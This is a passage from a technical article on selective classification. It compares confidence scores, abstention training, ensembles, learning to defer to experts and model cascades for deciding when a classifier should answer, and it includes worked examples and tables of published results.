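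For a class whose logit is a small distance $g$ below the top logit, the term is close to $e^{-pg/c}$. The same class would add $e^{-g/T}$ to the sum for MSP at temperature $T$, so normalization behaves roughly like temperature scaling with a separate temperature, $c/p$, for each input. A large $p$ corresponds to a low temperature and gives classes with low logits little weight.

Normalization also removes information about the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of an input's logits by 2 would raise its MSP but leaves its normalized score unchanged. With only two classes, the centred logits are $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input. The method is therefore unsuitable for two-class networks because it cannot rank their inputs.

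### The gains on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tuned each score on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested it on the other 45,000, repeating the experiment with ten random splits. The table shows the normalized AURC (0 for the oracle ordering, 1 for a random one) for two of the classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5% with MSP, and VGG16, which is older and less accurate.

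| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for log-likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit after $p$-normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalization reduced the figure for EfficientNet-V2-XL by 62%. The network could then classify 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate, a rate it could not reach at any coverage with MSP. On VGG16, no score was noticeably better than MSP, and both normalization and the logit margin made the ranking worse.

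Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained considerably from normalization and 26 did not. Counting gains of less than 0.01 as zero, the average gain was 0.069 across all 84 and roughly 0.10 across the 58 that benefited. These proportions may not hold for classifiers in general, because the sample included networks that Galil and colleagues had singled out, some for poor confidence scores.

Most of the gain didn't require normalization. A temperature tuned for AURC achieved 90% of the improvement on EfficientNet-V2-XL and 84% of the average improvement. Tuning for log-likelihood, the usual calibration procedure, achieved only about a third and a half, respectively. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the AURC-tuned temperature more than halved the normalized AURC. Rabanser and Papernot call the effect of temperature on ranking inherently limited, which fits the usual calibration procedure much better than it fits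 temperature scaling in general.

Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to cause poor rankings, but their results contradicted this. Networks with very high MSPs tended to rank well, and those that gained from tuning tended to be underconfident. Their explanation is that underconfident networks give too much probability to classes that are not serious candidates. All the successful scores reduce the influence of those classes, which would also explain why the same networks gained from each score.

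Cattelan and Silva suspect that training with soft labels, as in mixup and label smoothing, damages the ranking. Both methods did so in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Label smoothing shows how this could happen. With 1,000 classes and a common setting, the training target is about 0.9 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network that matches this target spreads a tenth of its probability over 999 classes, even for a photograph that it could classify with certainty. Small random differences in the 999 logits can then shift the photograph's maximum softmax probability. Cattelan and Silva did not test their suspicion by training networks with and without soft labels.

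After tuning, the order of the 84 classifiers by AURC was almost the same as their order by accuracy, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and a good confidence score largely disappeared. Applying softmax to the normalized logits ranked the inputs well, but it did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes made it worse.

The gains also persisted under some changes in the inputs. Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores for a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images and then tested them on artificially corrupted ones. At the second of five levels of corruption, the network's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. To regain 80.8% accuracy, it could answer 52.3% of the images with MSP, or 58.6% with the normalized score. On a newly collected test set, these coverages were 76.2% and 78.7%. They found each coverage using the labels of the shifted images, so the results show how well the ranking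 holds up under a shift, but not whether a threshold chosen on the original images would still work.

### Maps that differ between classes or groups

If different groups' confidence scores are transformed by different increasing functions, two inputs from different groups can swap places in the ranking, even though the order within each group stays the same.

Suppose a clinic classifies scans from two machines. A scan from the first machine scores 0.80, and one from the second scores 0.75. On labelled scans, the classifier's confidence is 0.15 too high for the first machine and correct for the second. Subtracting 0.15 from the first machine's scores lowers its scan to 0.65, so the second scan now ranks higher. The map applied to each machine's scores is strictly increasing, but the order of the two scans changes because the correction depends on which machine produced the scan, which the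 original score did not reflect.

Using a separate calibration map for each group can greatly improve accuracy at a given coverage. In the multicalibration example from the previous section, a predictor gave a probability of 0.7 to two equally large groups, but was right on 90% of one and 50% of the other. A single map leaves the groups tied, so accuracy at 50% coverage is 70%. With separate maps, the system can answer only the better group at that coverage and reach 90%.

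But the corrections have to be estimated from labels, and errors in the estimates also reorder inputs. Suppose both machines' scores are already correct and accuracy is about 75%. With 50 labelled scans per machine, chance alone would lower the first machine's scores by more than 0.05 relative to the second's, enough to wrongly reverse the pair, about 28% of the time. With 1,000 scans per machine, the figure would be about 0.5%.

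Vector scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ with $w_k z_k + b_k$, where the developer fits a separate $w_k$ and $b_k$ for each class on held-out data. For example, suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and two photographs have the logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2. Both have an MSP of 0.665. Lowering every cat logit by 0.5 reduces the MSP of the "cat" prediction to 0.547 and raises that of the "fox" prediction to 0.690, so the "fox" prediction now ranks higher. This improves the ranking if "cat" predictions are less reliable. Lowering the cat logits by more than 1 would change the first prediction to "dog", so vector scaling can also affect accuracy.

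Dirichlet scaling lets each class's new score depend on the log-probabilities of all the classes. For $K$ classes, it fits $K^2 + K$ parameters, compared with $2K$ for vector scaling. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Dirichlet scaling fits about a million parameters and vector scaling fits 2,000, while a held-out set of 5,000 images has only five per class.

These methods can therefore damage the ranking when there are many classes. Rabanser and Papernot report that *Confidence calibration of classifiers with many classes* (Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) found that vector scaling, Dirichlet scaling and histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot advise against all three for selective classification. This advice seems too broad for vector and Dirichlet scaling, whose corrections could be accurate when a classifier has a few classes and thousands of labels for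 each.

Their list of ways to improve the ranking also includes conformal methods, but not all of these can reverse the order of two predictions. A conformal p-value for a prediction is essentially the share of calibration examples with a score no higher than the prediction's. This share never falls as the score rises, so p-values computed from one common calibration set can create ties but cannot reverse the order. Computing them separately for each class or group can reverse it, for the same reason as with the two machines.

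An input-dependent temperature is the extreme case, in which every input gets its own map. The new information then comes from whatever determines the temperature. Cattelan and Silva point out that normalizing the logits before softmax is one such method, with a temperature proportional to their $p$-norm. It has only two parameters to tune, so it is much less likely to fit noise than a method with thousands.

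### Learning to predict correctness

A correctness head is a small network that uses a classifier's internal features to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. These features describe the input in much more detail than the logits do. For example, they may show that a photograph is blurred or that an object is partly hidden, even when the softmax confidence is high.

ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known example. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In the cat example, the classifier gives 0.665 to "cat", 0.245 to "dog" and 0.090 to "fox". The target is 0.665, the same as MSP, if the photograph shows a cat, and 0.245 if it shows a dog. When the classifier is wrong, some other class has a higher probability than the true one, so the target is below 0.5. The true class of a new photograph is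 unknown, so the head's estimate of this probability serves as the confidence score.

The main difficulty is finding enough mistakes to learn from. A modern network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the head needs images that the classifier did not train on. Rabanser and Papernot held out 20% of the training images for the loss predictors. On CIFAR-10 this gives 10,000 images, and a classifier with a 6% error rate misclassifies only about 600 of them. On StanfordCars it gives about 1,600 images, or eight per type of car. The classifier also loses a fifth of its training data, which may lower its accuracy and cancel some of the gain from a better ranking.

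Rabanser and Papernot recommend heads like ConfidNet but did not include one in their comparison of risk-coverage curves, so their loss-prediction results are only indirect evidence for such heads.

### Comparing an input with stored examples

Comparing an input with stored examples can also show whether a prediction is plausible. Trust Score, a method from 2018, computes confidence by dividing the input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. If an image predicted to be a cat is 2 units from the stored cats and 6 units from the nearest other class, the score is 3. If the distances are 5 and 4, the score is 0.8, even if the softmax confidence is the same in both cases.

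*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to models that combine images and language. To avoid retraining the original model, which may be too large or accessible only through a provider, the method computes a score with a separate model such as CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. The simplest score is the similarity between the image's vector and the predicted text's vector.

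Sarkar and colleagues measured this similarity between images of 101 human actions and their correct labels, and found that it varied much more for some actions than for others. Using one threshold for all actions therefore treats them unequally, as a single threshold did with the two scanning machines.

The method changes the score in two ways. It first finds the stored images most similar to the new one and takes a weighted average of their text vectors. It compares the predicted text with this average, which estimates what a correct text should look like. It then adjusts the similarity based on how similar alternative texts are. A similarity of 0.30 is weak evidence if a wrong text gets 0.29, while 0.27 is strong evidence if every wrong text gets less than 0.15. Because the adjustment differs between images, it can change their ranking.

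Sarkar and colleagues report that the method was better at abstaining than the plain similarity score and other baselines in captioning, image-text matching, and classification between similar categories. Such a method is most useful for captioning, because the number of possible captions is unlimited and MSP has no direct equivalent. For an ordinary classifier with available logits, a tuned score such as Cattelan and Silva's is a more relevant comparison.

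### Training a network to abstain

All the methods so far leave the original classifier unchanged. Three well-known methods from 2019 and 2020 instead train a network to classify and abstain at the same time.

SelectiveNet adds an output $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the network accepts an input. Training minimises the average loss weighted by this output, plus a penalty if average acceptance falls below a target coverage $c$:

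$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; c - \bar g\big)^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on example $i$, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The network can reduce the first term by giving difficult examples a low $g$, and the penalty stops it from giving nearly every example a low $g$. A further output learns to classify every example, so that the network also learns features useful for the difficult ones. The developer has to train a separate network for each target coverage.

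Deep Gamblers adds an extra class that means "abstain" and treats the probabilities as bets. If the true class is $y$, the loss is

$$-\ln\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right)$$

The number $o$ is between 1 and the number of classes, and a larger $o$ makes abstaining less attractive. With $o = 2$, if the most probable class has a true probability $\eta$ of at least one half, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives $2\eta - 1$ to that class and $2(1-\eta)$ to abstaining. The abstention output should then be 0.2 for $\eta = 0.9$ and 0.8 for $\eta = 0.6$, so ranking these inputs by it would be correct. But for every $\eta$ below one half, the best abstention output is 1, so a network that minimised this loss perfectly would give all its hardest inputs the same rank.

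Self-adaptive training also adds an abstention class, but changes the training targets too. Each example has a target $t$ for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After a period of ordinary training, every update moves $t$ a little towards the probability that the network currently gives to the label. The loss is

$$-\big[t \ln p_y + (1-t)\ln p_{\text{abstain}}\big]$$

and it is lowest when $p_y = t$ and $p_{\text{abstain}} = 1 - t$. Suppose each update moves $t$ a tenth of the way and the network keeps giving the label a probability of 0.2. After ten updates $t$ is 0.48, and the loss now favours an abstention output of 0.52. The network gradually stops trying to fit examples that it finds implausible, including mislabelled ones.

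A developer could also train a network to minimise AURC directly. The ranks of the inputs don't change smoothly with the network's parameters, but the developer can approximate AURC by multiplying each example's ordinary loss by the weight Zhou and colleagues derived for its position in the ranking. The risk is that this loss would concentrate on the most confident errors, which Traub and colleagues traced to ambiguous or mislabelled images on CIFAR-10.

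### Better ranking or a better classifier

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested whether the new outputs of these networks were useful for deciding when to abstain. They trained networks with each of the three methods, then ignored the acceptance or abstention output and ranked the inputs by MSP over the ordinary classes. Each network's predictions were the same with either score, so only the ranking differed. The table shows selective risk in percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, first with the method's own score and then with MSP.

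| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.44 → 7.89 | 8.42 → 8.11 | 8.80 → 8.04 |
| 70% | 3.38 → 2.21 | 3.30 → 2.58 | 2.71 → 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.05 → 0.85 | 1.55 → 1.31 | 1.18 → 0.88 |
| 30% | 1.04 → 0.64 | 1.09 → 0.96 | 0.67 → 0.59 |

MSP was better in all twelve comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. The last pair of figures corresponds to about ten errors and nine errors among 1,500 answers. When trained for a target coverage of 10%, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 99%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Feng and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore most of its training data.

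The results were probably poor because the extra output has its own parameters, which can fail on new inputs even when the classifier works well. Feng and colleagues conclude that the three methods earned their reputation because they produced better classifiers, not because they selected inputs better. Without abstention, the three networks were right on 86.2% to 86.5% of the images, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

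The experiment shows that the extra outputs ranked inputs worse than MSP on the same networks, but not that this kind of training leaves MSP's own ranking unchanged. Feng and colleagues' second proposal allows a partial check of the latter. They added a small multiple of the entropy of the predicted probabilities to the loss, which pushes the network to put more probability on one class. The table compares three versions of self-adaptive training on images of cars, food and general objects. The last column is a rough normalized AURC based on the risks they report at ten coverages.

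| Dataset | Training and score | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 70% coverage | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | Abstention output | 37.7% | 21.3% | 0.22 |
| StanfordCars | MSP | 37.7% | 20.7% | 0.19 |
| StanfordCars | MSP, with entropy term | 32.5% | 15.8% | 0.18 |
| Food101 | Abstention output | 16.4% | 4.9% | 0.17 |
| Food101 | MSP | 16.4% | 3.5% | 0.13 |
| Food101 | MSP, with entropy term | 16.3% | 3.5% | 0.12 |
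| ImageNet, 100 classes | Abstention output | 13.6% | 2.7% | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | MSP | 13.6% | 2.3% | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | MSP, with entropy term | 13.2% | 1.8% | 0.11 |

On StanfordCars, the full method reduced the risk at 70% coverage by 5.5 percentage points. Only 0.6 points came from switching the score to MSP. The rest came from the entropy term, which made the classifier 5.2 points more accurate. On Food101, the whole reduction at 70% coverage came from the change of score. A reader who saw only the risks at 70% coverage could not tell these cases apart.

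On the ImageNet subset, the entropy term seems to have improved the ranking as well as the accuracy, since the normalized AURC fell from 0.13 to 0.11. This is consistent with Cattelan and Silva's finding about underconfidence, because the entropy term pushes a network towards higher confidence. But each method had only three training runs, so the evidence is thin. On CIFAR-10 the differences were within the noise, and the risk at 80% coverage was already 0.69%, which leaves little room for improvement.

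### How ensembles reorder inputs

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different order of examples. To classify an input, the ensemble averages its networks' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest average. That average is also the confidence score.

Averaging lowers the score when the networks disagree. Suppose five networks all assign "cat" a probability of 0.85 for one photograph. For another, they assign it 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.25. The first network alone would rank the second photograph higher, but the averages are 0.85 and 0.64, so the ensemble reverses the order. No function of the first network's score alone can account for this disagreement, because its input doesn't include the other networks' scores.

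In *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (2023), Ding, Cao and Luo tested how much of an ensemble's benefit comes from the inputs on which its networks disagree most. They trained ensembles of five networks on three image datasets and three text datasets, and measured the spread of the five outputs on each test input. When they used the ensemble only for the half of the inputs with the most disagreement, and a single network for the rest, the risk-coverage curve was almost the same as the full ensemble's. When they used the ensemble only for the other half, the curve was almost the same as the single network's. Using the ensemble's output for only half of the inputs doesn't save any computation, because measuring disagreement requires running all five networks on every input.

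Ding and colleagues also proved that an ensemble has a lower selective risk than any of its members at low coverage, under three assumptions:

- Every input is either definite or ambiguous. On a definite input, all the networks output the same probabilities. On ambiguous inputs, their outputs vary, and their joint probability density is bounded. This rules out, for example, two networks that always output the same numbers on ambiguous inputs.
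- Among predictions with confidence close to 1, a single network makes more errors on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones.
- A single network gives confidence close to 1 to some definite inputs and some ambiguous ones.

The proof starts from the fact that if five probabilities average at least 0.99, each must be at least 0.95, because their combined distance from 1 is at most 0.05. On ambiguous inputs, the networks rarely all reach confidence that high for the same class. Ding and colleagues show that for $M$ networks, the chance of an average of at least $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-t)^M$, whereas for a single network the chance of a confidence of at least $t$ shrinks only in proportion to $1-t$.

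In the extreme case where the networks' probabilities for a class are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single network gives that class a probability of at least 0.99 one time in 100. The average of five networks reaches 0.99 about three times in a billion. Real networks agree much more often than this, and the proof also holds for dependent networks as long as the density is bounded.

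The ensemble and a single network have the same confidence on definite inputs. As the threshold approaches 1, ambiguous inputs therefore almost disappear from the ensemble's accepted set, while the single network still accepts some. Since the single network makes more errors on ambiguous inputs, the ensemble has lower risk at the same coverage. At very low coverage, this gain comes entirely from ranking, because the ensemble accepts almost only definite inputs and predicts the same labels for them as its members do.

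The theorem holds at every coverage below some limit but does not give the limit's value. Ding and colleagues estimated it to be above 50% on several datasets. In their experiments, the ensemble did better than a single network at every coverage on five of the six datasets. The exception was MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, where the single network did better at around 30% and 90% coverage. MRPC has only about 400 test examples, so one error at 30% coverage changes the risk by nearly a percentage point. The results were similar with other kinds of network and with ensembles of 20 members.

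The assumption about definite inputs can hold only approximately, since separately trained networks never agree exactly. The theorem also depends on how the system combines the networks. Variation can contain information about errors and still make a poor confidence score by itself. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, for example, a score based on variation between repeated runs did much worse than MSP on ImageNet.

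### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100: MSP, MSP after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble of five networks. They tested each with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50, and averaged the results over five training runs.

Temperature scaling improved ECE in every case but left E-AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both slightly, and the ensembles reduced E-AURC the most. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that only methods that can reorder the inputs can meaningfully improve selective classification.

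The conclusion agrees with the invariance result, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. Temperature scaling kept the original predictions, while self-adaptive training and the ensembles produced new classifiers. E-AURC usually falls when accuracy rises, even if the ranking is no better. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that training methods can affect ranking and accuracy together, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to either. Cattelan and Silva cite several studies suggesting that ensembles may just be better classifiers, with no special advantage in estimating uncertainty.

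A cleaner experiment would keep one network's predicted labels and use the other four networks only to rank those predictions. The confidence score would be the average probability that all five networks give to the first network's label. Any improvement over that network's MSP would then come from the ranking. Ding and colleagues' theorem predicts an improvement at low coverage, but its size at higher coverage is an open question.

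### MSP as a baseline, and the cost of beating it

MSP remains a strong score. Rabanser and Papernot chose it as their baseline because a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues found it was often hard to beat. Feng and colleagues' results also support this, as does the finding that 26 classifiers gained nothing from tuning. The choice of metric can also change which score performs best, so a small lead under one metric is weak evidence that a method is better.

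These findings are compatible with the large gains on EfficientNet-V2-XL. MSP works well when a network's softmax outputs are close to the true probabilities, or at least rank inputs in a similar order, but it can fail badly when training distorts those outputs. An average over many networks can hide this difference. A developer can find out which case applies by testing a few scores on labelled data.

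The methods differ widely in what they demand:

| Method | Labels needed after ordinary training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | None to compute it, some to check that it beats MSP | Almost none |
| $p$-normalization | Under 500 on ImageNet, under 100 on CIFAR-100 | Almost none |
| Separate maps for groups | Often hundreds per group | Almost none |
| Correctness head | Enough held-out data to include many errors | A small extra network |
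| Retrieval | A collection of examples from a similar domain | A search for every input, often a second model |
| Training to abstain | None | Retraining, once per coverage for SelectiveNet |
| Ensemble of five | None | Five times the training and prediction |

The figures for $p$-normalization are the numbers of labelled images Cattelan and Silva needed to nearly reach its best performance. On ImageNet they needed less than one image for every two classes, which was enough because the method has only one number to tune. It is therefore a sensible first method to try for a developer who already has a trained network with many classes.

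An ensemble of five networks takes much more computation than one of its members. The same computation could run a single larger network, which may be more accurate, and Cattelan and Silva found that after tuning, a more accurate classifier nearly always had the lower AURC. A fair comparison would give the ensemble and the single network the same total computation and tune the score for both, but none of the experiments described here did this.

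## Deferring to a person or another model

When a system abstains, the input usually still needs an answer. Deferral passes the input to a person or another model, whose answer becomes the system's answer. The benefit depends on both how likely the classifier is to get the input wrong and how well the recipient would handle it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence alone would pass these cases on. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the system makes fewer mistakes when the model classifies them itself. For a disease that the doctor knows very well, deferring may be better even when the model is fairly confident.

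### When deferring pays

Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is right on input $x$, and $\eta_2(x)$ the probability that the recipient is right. The recipient may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the results of a physical examination, and $\eta_2(x)$ then averages over what that information might be. Suppose a wrong final answer costs 1 and consulting the recipient costs $c$. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is $1-\eta_1(x)$. If the recipient answers, it is $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

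$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

Following this rule on every input minimises the total cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived it for $c = 0$ in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) extended it to any value of $c$ in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* Chow's rule is the special case in which the recipient is equally accurate on every input.

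The left side of the inequality is the gain from deferring. If the recipient can handle only a fixed share of inputs, the system should send those with the largest gains, because swapping one for an input with a smaller gain can't raise expected accuracy. Confidence thresholding selects inputs by their order in $\eta_1$ at best, and that order can differ from the order by gain.

### One deferral for two inputs

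Suppose an expert has time for one of two inputs, A and B, and the system estimates how likely the classifier and the expert are to be right on each.

| Input | Classifier's score | Expert's score | Gain | Classifier's score after recalibration | Gain after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

With the original scores, B has the larger gain and goes to the expert. Recalibration then lowers the classifier's scores from 0.90 to 0.80 for A and from 0.60 to 0.58 for B. This preserves the ranking, since A still has the higher score, but A now has the larger gain and goes to the expert. A selective classifier that had to decline one of the two inputs would decline B before and after recalibration.

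The change is an improvement only if the new scores are closer to the truth. If the new scores are exactly right, sending A gives 1.53 correct answers on average and sending B gives 1.50, but if the original scores are exactly right, A gives 1.55 and B gives 1.60. Calibration therefore affects deferral even when the number of deferred inputs is fixed, because the decision depends on the size of the difference between two scores.

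Rescaling both scores with the same function can also change the choice. Raising all four original scores to the fourth power gives gains of about 0.16 for A and 0.11 for B, so A would go to the expert. The one exception is when consulting is free and the expert's time is unlimited. The system then only has to check which score is higher, and applying the same strictly increasing function to both doesn't change that.

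Recalibration again preserves the ordering if the recipient is equally accurate on every input. The gain is then a constant minus the classifier's score, so the inputs with the lowest scores have the largest gains. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time on both A and B. The gains are 0.05 and 0.35 before recalibration and 0.15 and 0.37 after it, so B is deferred first in both cases. The number of deferrals can still change if the operator fixes the cost. With $c = 0.10$, the expert gets only B before recalibration but both inputs after it.

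### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule to optimize the performance of the whole system. Their loss counts the classifier's mistakes on the inputs it keeps and the recipient's mistakes on the inputs the classifier defers. Each training example needs an input, its true label, and the recipient's answer. They proved that if the recipient has the same loss on every example, the method is equivalent to learning an ordinary reject option with a fixed penalty. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, they found that learning to defer could make the whole system both more accurate and less biased.

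The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, because it changes in jumps as the network's parameters change. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Their network has one output for each class and an extra output for "defer", and a softmax turns all of them into probabilities. If $y$ is the true label and $m$ is the expert's answer, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

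When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training raises the probability of the true label. When the expert was right, training also raises the probability of deferring. At test time, the system defers if "defer" has a higher probability than every class.

To see why this gives the right rule, take an input on which class $k$ has a true probability $\eta_k$ and the expert is right with probability $q$. The expected loss is

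$$-\sum_k \eta_k \ln p_k - q \ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

The weights $\eta_k$ and $q$ add up to $1+q$, and the loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" has the highest probability exactly when $q$ exceeds the probability of the most likely class. For input B, that class has a probability of 0.60 and the expert's probability $q$ is 0.70. The best outputs are then 0.353 for the class and 0.412 for "defer", so the system defers. A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimizing it always gives the optimal decisions.

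A simpler method is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this also gives the optimal rule if both models can represent any function, but can fail if they can't. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, and the classifier is limited to a straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and doesn't separate the classes properly in either. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Part of the benefit then comes from changing the classifier, as it does when a network is trained to abstain.

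### When the expert's estimated accuracy exceeds 100%

An operator who has to charge for consultations, or ration them, needs the expert's correctness probability itself. The formula for $p_{\text{defer}}$ can be solved for it:

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{defer}}}{1-p_{\text{defer}}}$$

But the softmax allows $p_{\text{defer}}$ to exceed one half. If it is 0.6, the estimated probability that the expert is right is 1.5. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) tested how often this happens, using a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even after these estimates were capped at 1, the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy was 7.58%.

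Estimating the expert's probability of being correct as more than 1 does not by itself cause wrong decisions when consulting the expert is free. The expert's estimate is $p_{\text{defer}}/(1-p_{\text{defer}})$ and each class's is $p_k/(1-p_{\text{defer}})$, so the shared divisor doesn't change which is higher. These impossible values do matter when deferrals have a cost or a limit, because the decision then depends on the size of the gain. If "defer" has probability 0.6 and the top class 0.3, the estimates are 1.5 and 0.75, so deferring appears to gain 0.75. The true gain can't exceed 0.25 if the classifier's estimate is right, so this input may be deferred in place of one that would gain more.

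Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one that predicts whether the expert is right, each with its own output between 0 and 1. This reduced the ECE from 7.58% to 3.01%. On images of skin lesions, where a network that saw patient data simulated the expert, the distance between the distributions of predicted and actual expert error fell by about 70%. Accuracy in their experiments was at least comparable to that of the softmax version.

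Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) replied in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax does not cause the problem. They proved that the problem affects a family of symmetric surrogate losses, which treat "defer" as just another class. The class probabilities must add up to one, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can be anything from 0 to 1, and a symmetric loss doesn't account for this difference. Capping the estimates at 1 doesn't help much, because an estimate of exactly 1 is still overconfident.

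Their own loss uses a softmax for the classes and a separate bounded output for the expert. It is consistent, and its class probabilities sum to one, unlike those of the yes-or-no classifiers. A bounded estimate can still be miscalibrated, so a developer who relies on it should check it against held-out answers from the expert.

### Model cascades

A classifier can also defer to a larger model in a cascade, where a small model processes every input first and passes some on. The usual rule is to defer when the small model's MSP falls below a threshold. This often works as well as more elaborate methods, even though it uses no information about the larger model.

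Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this rule does as well as the optimal rule at every deferral rate if $\eta_1$ and $\eta_1 - \eta_2$ rank inputs in the same order. A second model that is equally accurate on every input satisfies this condition, but so do some others. With the original scores of A and B, the expert's accuracy is 0.25 higher on A than on B, but the classifier's is 0.30 higher, so using confidence alone gives the right choice.

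They identified three situations in which the condition can fail:

- The second model may be a specialist. A confidence threshold then sends it inputs outside its speciality, on which it does worse than the first model.
- Some labels may be random. Both models are then no better than chance on the affected inputs, so deferring them wastes computation.
- The test data may differ from the training data in ways that affect the two models differently.

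Knowing the second model's confidence would help in all three cases, but getting it means running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small deferral network that receives only the first model's class probabilities. They ran both models on held-out images and labelled each image 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these labels for a given input is its gain, so a network that predicts them well approximates the optimal rule.

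In the specialist test, the first model was a small network trained on all ImageNet classes. The second was a larger network trained on all the dog images, which cover 119 classes, and on a varying share of the other images. When the second model was trained on all the other images too, deferring based on confidence was highly competitive. When it was trained on only a few percent of them, the trained deferral rules did better, especially when the cascade deferred few images, because they learned to defer images of dogs.

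They also randomised the training labels of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The trained rules again beat deferring by confidence over a large range of deferral rates, because they learned to keep images on which the first model had extremely low confidence, which reverses part of the confidence ranking.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives results for a cascade whose second model is much weaker overall than the first. Its random-deferral results imply that the first model alone is right about 67.6% of the time and the second about 43.1%. The table shows the whole cascade's accuracy under different deferral rules, including one that estimates the difference in correctness between the two models.

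| Share of inputs deferred | Random choice | First model's confidence | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 55.3% | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 53.9% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 48.0% |

At the two highest deferral rates, choosing inputs by confidence was worse than choosing them at random. The trained rule was much better, but even at 25% it left the cascade less accurate than the first model alone. Forcing a system to defer a fixed share of inputs can therefore lower accuracy if too few of them have a positive gain.

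A trained deferral rule reduces to the confidence rule if the second model's mistakes can't be predicted from the first model's outputs, because the best guess is then that the second model is equally accurate on every input. The deferral network can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other images, even a small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did well on its training data but failed to generalise.

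### Early exits

The early-exit networks from the section on temperature scaling are cascades inside a single network, and running their later classifiers takes extra computation.

Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibrating the classifiers can lead to poor exit decisions. A calibrated classifier gives low confidence to an image that no classifier in the network gets right, so the image goes through the whole network even though continuing gains nothing.

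They also prove that if every classifier in the network gave the true class probabilities for every input, all the classifiers would be identical and the network could always stop at the first one. Later classifiers are useful only because the earlier ones miss something. Calibrating each classifier separately doesn't show what that classifier misses or whether a later one would find it.

Their alternative adds a small network at each exit to predict whether stopping there is right. Its inputs are the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the probabilities of the same classes at earlier exits. It learns from held-out images on which all the classifiers have run. The table gives accuracy when the multi-exit network may use 25% or 50% of its full computation.

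| Network and dataset | Computation | Original confidence | After temperature scaling | Trained stopping score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
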